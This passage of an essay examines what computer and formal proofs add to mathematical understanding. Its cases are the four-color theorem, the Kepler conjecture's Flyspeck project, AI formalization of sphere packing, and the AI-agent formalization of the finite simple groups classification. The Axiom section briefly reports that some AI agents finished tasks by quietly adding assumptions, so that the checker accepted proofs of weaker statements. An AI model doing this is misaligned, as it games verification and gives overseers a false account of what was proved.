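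Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to this part of the argument in the same year. They agreed that trusting a computer's calculation involves experience, but said that trusting a person's does too, so the four-color theorem was nothing new in this respect. The history supports them. Wilson reports that Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typos. Anyone who trusted the corrected pages was relying on her to have paid attention. Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only *a posteriori*, but he thinks a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

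In *Computers, Justification, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2007), Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord separated finding a proof, which may take large and complicated programs, from checking it, which takes one small program that never changes. They argued that if people need to trust only the checker, their justification isn't fundamentally different from that given by a surveyable proof and can count as *a priori*. This doesn't fully answer Tymoczko, because somebody still has to run the checker on a physical machine and see what it reports. But a small checker that people use on many other proofs is much less likely to contain an unnoticed mistake than code written for a single theorem.

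### What the formal proof added

Arkoudas and Bringsjord could cite a real example, because Georges Gonthier had completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq. Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that people had lacked a good way to check the earlier proofs, which combined text they could check with code they could not reasonably check by reading. Running the code again was weak evidence, because a programmer's error would give the same wrong answer every time.

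Gonthier began in 2000 by proving that part of the 1997 code was correct. This left open whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do, and he decided that only formalizing the whole theorem would settle this. Once he had proved that his program for testing reducibility gives correct answers, Coq could establish that a configuration was reducible by running the program, even when this meant going through 20 million cases. A skeptic no longer has to read any of this, but does have to read the definitions used in the theorem's statement, which take about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines on the real numbers.

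The formal proof largely settled whether the theorem was correct, but Gonthier believes it did more, calling formal proof a tool that "compels us to understand why a proof works". His example is a new way of saying that a map is flat. He described maps by how three permutations act on points placed at the corners of countries, and found that Euler's formula holds for such a structure exactly when a certain kind of path through it is impossible. Working out this theory took a few years, while the reducibility part took a few months of part-time work. The understanding he gained was mostly of maps in general. He took the 633 configurations from the 1997 proof, and his formalization gives no new reason why they are enough.

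### Why the complaint about explanation remained

Thurston thought the controversy reflected a wish to understand and had little to do with doubts about correctness. Some of the doubts were real, as the work of Robertson and his colleagues shows, but Thurston was right that people also had a separate complaint. Wilson quotes the mathematician Ian Stewart, who objected that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". The best explanation Stewart could find for why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists was that it just does.

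Suppose a mathematician lived for tens of thousands of years and checked every case by hand. She could survey the proof, and Tymoczko would have no reason to say that she knew the theorem by experiment, but she still couldn't answer Stewart. Kempe's readers, by contrast, could survey his proof and follow his reasons, but the proof was wrong, and eleven years passed before Heawood pointed this out.

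Secco and Pereira describe O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between two kinds of surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if she can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Tymoczko used "surveyable" for both. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's proof locally, but its plan is easy to survey globally, since anyone who has followed the definitions can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem. Stewart wanted something different from both, a reason why such a set exists.

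The mathematician Ted Swart argued in 1980 that if this proof isn't explanatory, then no proof by exhaustion is, because they all list cases and confirm that each has the required property. That seems too strong, because Kempe's treatment of countries with two, three and four sides also lists cases and still explains them. Euler's formula shows why small countries have to be on the list, and a reader who has seen how a chain frees a color for the four-sided country knows why that case works. A reader of the computer proofs learns that the configurations passed, but gets no comparable reason why this collection should be enough.

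### What people understood, and what they didn't

Mathematicians who knew the plan could explain where it fails on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. There F + V = E, so the charges add up to 0 instead of 12, and a map can consist entirely of hexagons. Seven hexagons can cover a torus so that each borders the other six, and that map needs seven colors. Mathematicians could also adapt the plan, as Thomas's student Tom Fowler did when he extended the 1997 proof to settle a conjecture about which maps have only one four-coloring, apart from swapping the colors. Discharging became a standard tool in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines, which can represent maps.

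They knew much less about why particular configurations are reducible. Haken recalled that Heesch could look at a configuration and say whether it was reducible, and Wilson puts Heesch's accuracy at 80 percent or better. Heesch also found three features that seemed to prevent reducibility. No one has found a reducible configuration with any of these features or proved that none exists.

In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer center at Brookhaven laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if one configuration, later known as the horseshoe, passed the standard test. Heesch recognized it as one that had already passed. Shimamoto asked for it to be checked again, and after 26 hours the computer showed that it failed. Even Heesch, the leading expert, had no argument about the horseshoe that could have replaced the calculation.

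Appel and Haken chose their configurations partly for convenience. If the computer couldn't show that a configuration was reducible within 90 minutes on one IBM machine, or 30 on a faster one, they dropped it and used others, which were usually easy to find. So some configurations may be missing from their list only because computers were slow in 1976. The discharging rules of 1997 have a similar history. Thomas gives a geometric interpretation for the first few, which send charge from a vertex with five neighbors to nearby ones with at least seven. These rules didn't quite work, so he and his colleagues found the rest by trial and error, without geometric intuition behind them.

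This flexibility helped verification, because Appel and Haken could replace a faulty configuration without losing the proof. Wilson remarks that they effectively had many thousands of proofs. The flexibility also changes Stewart's question to why sets that work are so easy to find. There is probably no special reason why the particular sets of 1,482 or 633 configurations work, since so many other sets would have worked too.

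### The new proof of 2026

A proof published in March 2026 gives a partial answer. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) follow the earlier proofs' general plan but use a longer list of more than 8,200 configurations. The earlier proofs found one reducible configuration in each map, near a place where the charge was still positive after discharging. Inoue and colleagues show that a map contains many, none touching another, and that their number grows in proportion to the size of the map. (Some are short loops of countries, which also allow the map to be made smaller.) They find them even in "flat" areas, where the charge is zero everywhere.

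This makes coloring maps much faster, because a computer can remove many configurations in one round. For a map with n countries, the 1997 method takes a number of steps proportional to n², and the new one takes a number proportional to n log n. For a million countries, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that the researchers are now trying to use their techniques on surfaces such as the torus, where flat areas matter more.

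If reducible configurations turn up almost everywhere, it is less of a coincidence that every map contains one, but the evidence that they do is another computer search. The researchers ran a program that reported neighborhoods without a known reducible configuration, found new configurations for those, and repeated this until the program reported none. There were more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighborhoods to cover, so the program had to sort them into groups. Stewart could now ask why reducible configurations are so common, and he would find the same kind of answer in the proof as before.

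Inoue and colleagues want readers to follow the mathematics and the algorithms, and leave only the running of the programs to a machine. They write that "no human needs to look at our configurations", and that they used a computer wherever the code for checking cases was easier to understand than the same check done by hand. The proof has no formal version. The researchers say that formalizing it would require a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of the programming language C++, and that the computation is much bigger than the one Gonthier formalized.

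Other mathematicians have looked for a proof without a computer. Feghali (2024) offers a 13-page proof in *A shorter proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, and Ding (2025), in *A Constructive Proof of the Four-Color Theorem*, offers a proof that builds up the coloring region by region without reducible configurations. Inoue and colleagues evidently don't accept either, since they write in the October 2026 version of their paper that all correct proofs use computers. Many published proofs of this theorem have turned out to be wrong, so it would be unwise to rely on a new one before experts have checked it. Carsten Thomassen, who co-wrote the computer proof, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

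*A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) uses ideas from topology to give the first new proof in 111 years that Birkhoff's diamond is reducible. Applying the method to the other 632 configurations of the 1997 proof would take no new theory, but it would produce another long list. Kempe's original proof failed on the pentagon. According to the paper, showing that the pentagon alone meets a version of the new condition would complete that proof, which has only a handful of cases.

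## What did machine checking of the Kepler conjecture settle?

The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent. Johannes Kepler proposed it in 1611, and Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Like the proof of the four-color theorem, theirs reduces the possible counterexamples to a finite list and uses a computer to rule them out. But the referees of this proof gave up before they could certify it, so Hales turned to formal proof to verify it.

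### From infinitely many balls to a list of graphs

Hales and Ferguson first had to reduce a problem about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its neighbors. Giving each ball the region of space closer to its center than to any other ball's center works for disks in the plane, but it fails for balls. As Hales explains in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), some balls can have smaller regions than they would in the pyramid. Twelve neighbors can enclose a ball in a regular dodecahedron, of which it fills about 75.5 percent. Regular dodecahedra can't fill space on their own, so other regions nearby must be larger, and a proof has to average the small regions with the larger ones in some way. Much of the work went into finding a division of space that does this.

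The target of a later version of the proof is an especially simple statement called the "local annulus inequality." It concerns a ball of radius 1 and the surrounding balls of the same size whose centers are between 2 and 2.52 away from its center. Each surrounding ball gets a score that falls steadily from 1 at distance 2, where the balls touch, to 0 at distance 2.52. The inequality is that these scores never add up to more than 12. In the orange pyramid every ball touches twelve others, so the total is exactly 12. Thirteen touching balls would score 13, so the inequality implies the older theorem that a ball can touch at most twelve others of its size.

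An arrangement that scored more than 12 would be a counterexample. Marking the neighbors in such an arrangement as points on a sphere and joining those that are close together produces a graph that can be drawn without crossings. Hales showed that this graph would have to meet a long list of conditions, and he called graphs that meet them "tame". A computer listed all the tame graphs. The 1998 list had over 5,000, and the later version has 18,762.

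The computer then has to show that no real arrangement of balls matches any graph on the list. The distances and angles obey nonlinear conditions, which are hard to solve, so the computer replaces them with looser linear ones. Hales, Adams and colleagues illustrate this in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) with the conditions x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. They replace x² with a new variable y and keep only the fact that y is at least 4. Then x + y is at least 6, so it can't be at most 3. Any solution of the original conditions would also satisfy the looser ones, so the original conditions have no solution either. For about half of the graphs, the looser conditions did have solutions, and the computer had to split the problem into cases. This produced 43,078 linear programs in all.

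The proof also needs nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, with at most six variables each, because the lengths of six edges determine a tetrahedron. A computer proves them with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers. For example, suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. On that range, arctan x stays between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference is between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't rule out a negative value. If we split the range at 1.5, the difference is at least 1 − 0.99 on the left half and at least 1.5 − 1.11 on the right, so it is positive on both. The actual programs use better approximations, but they also keep splitting the range until they have proved the inequality on every piece.

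### Why the referees stopped

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof. According to Jeffrey Lagarias, whom Hales and colleagues quote, the referees checked many specific assertions, found them essentially correct in every case, and became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. But people find it hard to check every step of such a proof reliably. After several years the referees were exhausted and quit.

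They seem to have had an overview of the proof without being able to verify it. The problem's history of false proofs was a reason to want more than their conviction. Hales had published counterexamples to one that Wu-Yi Hsiang, a Berkeley professor, announced around 1990. The *Annals* published a version of the new proof in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* editors also issued a policy that the computer part of a proof "may not be checked line-by-line". They would examine what the authors had done to prevent errors. For instance, Hales and Ferguson had each written their own code for the inequalities and compared the results.

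### How Flyspeck divided the work

In January 2003, while the paper was still under review, Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof. He called it Flyspeck, which contains the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The project took about 20 work-years and half a million lines, and finished in 2014. The official account, which has 22 authors, appeared in a journal in 2017.

| Part | Main contributors | Computing time |
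| --- | --- | --- |
| Written text, about 300 pages | Groups in Pittsburgh and Hanoi, using John Harrison's libraries of geometry and analysis | About 5 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Alexey Solovyev | About 5,000 processor-hours |
| List of tame graphs | Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow | A few hours |
| Linear programs | Steven Obua, then Solovyev | About 15 hours |

Hales writes that a formal proof of a lemma advances such a project no matter where it comes from. A contributor needs only the definitions and the statement of the lemma, and the checker verifies the proof. The team therefore made the chapters of the blueprint, the human-readable plan for the formal proof, as independent of one another as possible.

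People still had to connect the parts. Bauer and Nipkow, who used the proof assistant Isabelle, defined a planar graph as anything that a certain drawing algorithm produces. The text part of the proof, written in the proof assistant HOL Light, defined planarity through Euler's formula. Both definitions are reasonable, but someone who understood the purpose of each had to prove that they agree well enough. Hales did some of this work and found it very unpleasant, because the algorithm had reached him through three translations of an old Java program. The team also copied the statement about tame graphs from Isabelle into HOL Light by hand, which Hales calls the weakest link in the project.

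Formalization revealed hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in a step called the main estimate, and Hales and five colleagues corrected it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The program that listed the graphs also had a bug. The 1998 calculation never ran the faulty lines, but the bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs.

Flyspeck settled the Kepler conjecture, but it did not certify the proof that the referees had struggled with. Hales and colleagues formalized a rewritten proof with new code, and they say they can't vouch for the original. A skeptic now mainly has to check the hand-copied statement, the definitions and the final theorem. The theorem says that for every packing there is a constant c such that a spherical container of radius r ≥ 1 holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² centers of balls of radius 1. The container has r³ times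 the volume of one ball, so the first term corresponds to the familiar density of about 74 percent. The second term allows for balls near the wall.

### What people could explain afterwards

At the end of the project, Hales had an overview of the whole proof. He had designed it, and he wrote a book, *Dense Sphere Packings*, about its new form. Other people could get an overview from the book, or from a short theorem in HOL Light stating that the inequalities and the list of graphs together imply the conjecture. But most of the 22 authors didn't need an overview to do their part.

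The plan of the proof also became easier to follow, though more of the reasons were hidden in the calculations. Each week Hales asked himself whether it would help more to revise the mathematics or to formalize what he had, and until shortly before the end he always decided to revise. In 2007, when the text was nearly 600 pages long and Hales feared it would reach 1,000, Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide space. Adopting it made the text much shorter but added cases and lengthened the calculations. The team now used the computer freely, whereas the 1998 proof had used it as a last resort.

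The local annulus inequality can be understood without the rest of the proof. Mathematicians have also used it to settle two other open problems, Bezdek's strong dodecahedral conjecture and Fejes Tóth's contact conjecture. This is an advantage over the million cubes in the Pythagorean triples proof. But the explanation for why the score can't exceed 12 is still that a computer went through 18,762 graphs and ruled them all out. The thousand inequalities don't explain much either. Hales says there was extraordinary freedom in choosing them, and the ones in the formal proof are completely different from those of 1998.

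Most of the gain in human understanding came from Hales rewriting the proof. The machine checking gave him a reason to rewrite it, and took so long that he had years to do so.

### A shorter proof in eight dimensions

Mathematicians can also pack balls in spaces of more than three dimensions, where a point is a list of coordinates. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the best packing in eight dimensions centers the balls on the points of the E₈ lattice. These are the points whose eight coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, and add up to an even number. The distance between any two of these points is √2, √4, √6 or another square root of an even number, and there is one point per unit of volume.

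Her proof follows a plan that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. It uses a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. For any lattice, the Poisson summation formula says that

sum of f over the lattice = (1/v) × sum of f̂ over the dual lattice

where v is the volume per lattice point and the dual is a companion lattice. Suppose that f is never positive at distances of √2 or more from the origin, that f̂ is never negative, and that f(0) and f̂(0) are both 1. Now take any lattice whose points are at least √2 apart. On the left, every term except f(0) is zero or negative, so the sum is at most 1. On the right, every term is zero or positive, so the total is at least 1/v. Therefore v is at least 1, and no lattice can pack the balls more tightly than E₈ does. Cohn and Elkies extended the argument to packings that aren't lattices.

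For E₈, v equals 1, so every term we dropped must be zero. Since E₈ is its own dual, f and f̂ must both vanish at √2, √4, √6 and so on. *The work of Maryna Viazovska* (2022) recounts that Cohn and Elkies conjectured that such a "magic function" exists. Nobody could find it for thirteen years. Viazovska built one from modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions from number theory. Beyond distance √2, her function is sin²(π|x|²/2) multiplied by an integral, and the sine is zero exactly when |x|² is an even number. She gave the transform the same zeros by adding two pieces together, one equal to its own transform and the other equal to minus its own transform.

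Someone who has followed this argument can explain what is special about E₈ and see why the method has trouble in three dimensions. *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (2016) notes that uncountably many different packings are equally good in three dimensions. A magic function would have to vanish at every distance that occurs in any of them.

Cohn (2016), in *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing*, suggests measuring a proof's complexity by how long mathematicians take to digest it. Several people understood Viazovska's proof within days. Within a week, she, Cohn and three others had adapted it to 24 dimensions, where the best packing comes from the Leech lattice. This adaptation is strong evidence that they understood the proof.

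### What the AI formalization added

Hardly anyone doubted Viazovska's proof of the best sphere packing in eight dimensions, but in March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize it in Lean. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, says that the participants wanted to revisit the results, understand them better, and build libraries for later work. They wrote a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of code. In February 2026, the startup Math, Inc. used its AI system Gauss to complete the formal proof in five days. Two more weeks of work produced a formal proof for 24 dimensions from the published paper alone. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that the two proofs total about 200,000 lines, which Gauss had cut from a peak of 500,000.

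Avigad calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because everyone already knew the theorem was correct. The code supports his view: in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026), Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues found that Gauss often repeated a pattern where a person would have stated a reusable lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely the code follows the argument in the blueprint, so people couldn't yet say exactly which proof they had.

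"Worthless" is still a little harsh, because Gauss also proved a general result about modular forms that the theorem didn't strictly need and that other people may be able to use. But the team lost opportunities to learn. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that Hariharan and his colleagues had planned to make part of the project a student's thesis. Flyspeck was slow enough that Hales kept looking for better mathematics. With Gauss, people have to decide separately to look for better mathematics after the theorem is verified.

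### Is reliability what matters most?

Hales thinks reliability matters most. In an October 2026 guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, he writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". This is easy to appreciate given his experience with the Kepler conjecture, where twelve experts understood the approach but couldn't certify the result, and a formal proof could. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true, whether or not she reads the proof. On this view, dividing a proof among people or AI agents who each see only a part does little harm, as long as a sound checker accepts the whole.

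Everything then depends on the checker, especially for proofs that nobody will read. Hales mentions a 13-million-line AI formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic produced in 11 days. Checkers can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes how Lean accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, in July 2026. A slightly outdated version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Triggering the Lean bug required bypassing the normal way of entering definitions, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report. That is a much better record than peer review's, though Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises people to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

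James Weatherall and Jesse Wolfson had already argued against the general view in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* in February 2026. They hold that a proof's correctness, in the sense that someone could formalize it, is neither sufficient nor necessary for it to do what mathematicians want from proofs. It isn't sufficient because a correct theorem can be trivial or unconnected to anything else, and because a good proof also shows why its conclusion is true. They recall Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that rules on any mathematical statement. Rav thought such an oracle would end mathematics, since people develop new concepts and methods while they look for proofs.

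To show that correctness isn't necessary, Weatherall and Wolfson point to Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895, which founded algebraic topology and was full of errors. One of its false claims led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century. They largely accept the objection that a failed proof may be inspiring but doesn't establish anything. They agree that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments to justify their beliefs, and say that errors help mathematicians find those arguments. So this half of their thesis is less of a challenge to Hales than it sounds.

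The claim that correctness isn't sufficient is much stronger, and sphere packing supports it. Viazovska's paper allowed five people to solve the problem in 24 dimensions within a week, but it would be worth less than the 200,000 lines from Gauss if reliability were all that mattered.

Weatherall and Wolfson go too far, however, when they say that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians do. Mathematicians used the local annulus inequality to prove two other conjectures, even though nobody can explain the calculations behind it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, take a similar position, arguing that a theorem becomes credible when people read, criticize and generalize it, and that the human attention this requires is scarce. The Kepler conjecture supports their point about attention but fits poorly with the rest of their argument,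 because referees spent years reading the proof in this way and a machine was still needed to finish checking it.

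## Can a group understand a proof that no member knows in full?

Hales could explain how the parts of the Kepler proof fit together because he had planned it himself. Nobody has ever been in that position with the classification of the finite simple groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof over several decades, in hundreds of papers, and one of its leading experts says he doesn't know of anyone who has read them all. Many mathematicians rely on the theorem anyway. Some philosophers think that a community can know or understand such a proof even if no member does.

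### What the classification says

The theorem is about finite groups, which also appear in McKay's proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Multiplying two of them means doing one after the other.

Most groups break down into smaller ones. For example, the hours on a six-hour clock form a group in which 4 + 5 = 3. If we keep track only of whether an hour is odd or even, we get a group with two elements, and the even hours form a group with three. A subgroup we can separate in this way, like the even hours, is a normal subgroup. A group is simple if its only normal subgroups are itself and the identity alone, so we can't break it down further. The rotations of the cube break down into three simple groups with two elements each and one with three (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24).

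According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the following list:

- the cyclic groups of prime order, which are clocks with a prime number of hours
- the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, built from finite number systems
- 26 sporadic groups that fit into no family, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

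The hard part is proving that the list of finite simple groups is complete. In Rachel Thomas's *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (2015), Ronald Solomon, one of the experts, says that nobody would be embarrassed if chemists found a new element next year, but that a new finite simple group would embarrass the people who claim to have proved that they know them all.

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every finite simple group except the clocks has an even number of elements. McKay's theorem for p = 2 then implies that the number of solutions of x² = 1 in such a group is even. Since 1 is always a solution, there must be another, called an involution. Richard Brauer had suggested in 1954 that mathematicians could identify a simple group from an involution's centralizer, the smaller group of elements that commute with the involution. Much of the classification works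 backward from possible centralizers to the whole group.

### How a hundred mathematicians divided the work

Hales's *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) credits Feit and Thompson's paper with clearing the way for the collaboration that followed. The philosophers Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell tell the collaboration's history in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2023), drawing on work by the historian Alma Steingart. Many participants got to know one another during a special year on group theory in Chicago in 1960–61. Afterwards they took up problems because the project needed them solved, and dropped any that they found somebody else was working on. Nobody managed the project, though Daniel Gorenstein came closest. In the early 1970s he proposed a 16-step plan for finding the missing simple groups, sorting the known ones and proving that there were no others.

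These steps were much more meaningful than the million cubes of the Pythagorean triples proof. A group theorist could say what a step was for and why its methods might work, and people working on different steps shared some of their tools. But each step was enormous, with single papers running to 261 or 461 pages. In 1980 Gorenstein estimated that the proof filled 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages, and by 1994 he and his coauthors had raised the page estimate to between 10,000 and 15,000. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think this vagueness shows the limits of his overview, although he was probably better placed than anyone to have one.

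Even specialists could not follow some parts. The mathematician Paul Fong, reviewing the 261-page paper, admitted that he had neither read it all nor followed all the details. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a 1969 paper by John Walter, and later told an interviewer that the referee couldn't follow it either. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, emphasizes how much the project owed to face-to-face contact. On her account, group theorists accepted papers partly because they knew and trusted the authors. They also accepted that the papers contained many "local errors", meaning mistakes that an expert could fix with known methods without affecting the conclusion.

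### The quasithin gap

Gorenstein announced that the mathematicians had completed the proof in February 1981. But they had only a faulty sketch for the quasithin groups, which are roughly the small cases in one branch of the argument. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith dealt with these groups in a two-volume work of 1,221 pages, published in 2004. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Koichiro Harada and Solomon later filled in another omitted case.

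Feit had written in 1983 that experts expected any errors to be minor and none to add a new group to the list. He was wrong about the size of the errors, but so far he has been right about the list. Gorenstein argued that so many people had worked on simple groups from so many directions that somebody would have found any group missing from the list. This argument is reasonable for groups, because a new one would make its discoverer famous, but it is weaker for errors in papers that hardly anyone reads. Even for groups, Thompson was less confident. Solomon recalled a colleague asking Thompson whether he would ever be able to find a group if the classification had missed one. Thompson said there was no chance, so even one of the main contributors couldn't predict where the result would fail.

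### Rewriting the proof before its authors retire

Gorenstein worried that without a coherent account the proof would "gradually become lost to the living world of mathematics". In the early 1980s he and Richard Lyons began a second-generation proof, and in 1982 they recruited Solomon. They wanted to put the argument in one place, correct local errors, use ideas developed too late for the original papers, and show how the parts connect. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared.

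The authors originally expected 3,000 to 4,000 pages. By 2015, Solomon expected about ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages. The tenth volume came out in 2023. A contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive described the last volumes as near completion and the series as about 5,000 pages long, but in August 2026 Nie and colleagues still called the program ongoing and a major undertaking. Even the finished series will rely on some results from elsewhere, including theorems about signalizer functors, a method for assembling information from several centralizers.

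People do read these volumes. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2022), Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank more than a dozen people by name for finding errors. Others have reworked parts of the subject. Flavell's *A new proof of the Nonsolvable Signalizer Functor Theorem* (2016) derives one of the main tools from a general theory of the symmetries of finite groups, and he prefers to see the theorem as a high point of that theory rather than an isolated result. Fitting the theorem into a new argument is good evidence that he understands it, but it is only one tool.

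Understanding of the proof as a whole is more likely to be lost. In 2015 Stephen Ornes wrote in Scientific American that Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon, then aged 66 to 71, might be the only living people who understood the proof. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith told him. The four had published a 350-page outline in 2011, prompted by another mathematician's remark that no single person could comprehend the proof as then envisaged. Solomon and Lyons were also looking for successors, but many younger mathematicians considered the theorem finished. Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, who had taken a class from Solomon, did join them.

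An outline can record the plan, but not everything that an expert uses when a step fails. The original authors relied on some theorems so familiar to them that nobody wrote them down. Steingart borrows the term "uninvention" from studies of nuclear weapons, which argue that people could lose the ability to build the weapons if the practical knowledge disappeared. Mathematicians could similarly keep all the papers on the classification but lose the ability to repair them.

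### The gap that AI agents found in 2026

On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom released a complete formal proof in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The formalization follows the first-generation proof, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books as sources.

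According to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Axiom started from a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents claimed from a shared list. Some agents finished their tasks by quietly adding an assumption. The article compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy trucks by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because they were correct proofs of weaker statements. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them.

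On October 13 the agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone. They could keep producing proofs, but it was hard to tell how many of the important steps they had settled or how far away the goal was. Axiom responded by making the tasks smaller and requiring the agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the needed result. So even a project aimed only at verification needed some explanation of why the parts would suffice.

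The agents also found many small slips in the published literature and 34 problems that Axiom considers noteworthy. One of these was a false equation in a lemma from Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups. In one example, the two supposedly equal quantities were 1 and 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality corrected the lemma, but a later argument relied on the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

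The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which identifies the groups that can be unbalanced. A group is unbalanced if the centralizer of some involution has a normal subgroup of odd size that doesn't lie inside a normal subgroup of odd size in the whole group (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). For example, the rearrangements of seven cards that take an even number of swaps form an unbalanced group. One involution in it swaps card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. Its centralizer includes the rearrangements that only cycle cards 5, 6 and 7, and together with the identity these form a normal subgroup of the centralizer with three elements. Because the whole group is simple, it has no normal subgroup of odd size that contains these three elements.

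In a 1986 proof, Walter assumed that a certain operation never leads outside a particular family of groups. The agents found a counterexample that starts with PSL₂(49), a group of 2 × 2 matrices with entries from a number system of 49 elements. This system has a symmetry, much like swapping i for −i, that fixes seven elements. The matrices fixed by the symmetry lead to PSL₂(7), which isn't in Walter's family.

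Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon. A theory Solomon had proposed in 1976 suggested a way around the gap, and the agents used it to construct and prove a new theorem, which appears in a 35-page paper. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that uses first-generation methods and doesn't need the new theorem.

The error had gone uncorrected for forty years, which is evidence against assuming that somebody would have noticed it by now. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof "fixable" if experts in the relevant community could easily correct its errors without substantial new mathematics. Walter's proof seemed to fall short of this standard when Axiom needed a new theorem to get past the error, but it looked more fixable once the shorter route was found. It can be hard to tell whether an error is local until somebody has repaired it.

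### How physicists vouch for a result together

Particle physicists face a similar problem. ATLAS and CMS, the CERN collaborations that announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, each have around 3,000 authors. Some members calibrate parts of the detector, some write the software that reconstructs particles from its electrical signals, and others simulate what known processes would produce. A smaller team then searches for one kind of event, such as a Higgs boson turning into two photons, and relies on calibrations and simulations that its members often could not have made.

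One team often gives another a measurement with an uncertainty. In a 2015 paper with 5,154 authors, the two collaborations combined four measurements of the Higgs boson's mass, which ranged from 124.5 to 126.0 GeV, and got 125.09 GeV with an uncertainty of 0.24 GeV. Suppose that two teams each have an uncertainty of 0.4 GeV. If their errors are independent, the average has an uncertainty of 0.4/√2, or about 0.28 GeV, but if both errors come entirely from the same calibration, averaging doesn't reduce them. Whoever combines the results therefore has to know enough about how each team worked to say which errors they share. The fourth worker in the proof about n⁵ − n had a similar job, because multiplying 2, 3 and 5 was safe only if they had no common factor.

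Before a collaboration publishes, members who did not do the analysis review it. The team writes a detailed internal note, and a committee of colleagues questions the team about its methods. In many searches, the team must settle its methods before it looks at the data where a signal would appear, so that nobody can adjust them to get a more exciting result. The draft paper then goes to the whole collaboration for comments. A member who knows only about the magnets can't check the photon calibration, but she can know that people with the right skills tried to find fault with it, and that she would have heard about unresolved objections.

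This process also determines what the collaboration as a whole can claim. LSE's *Who Knows?* describes a jury whose members all know that the defendant is guilty, but only from evidence that the jury may not use. The jury therefore lacks knowledge that every juror has. Physicists who are privately convinced by an early graph are in a similar position until their colleagues have reviewed the analysis.

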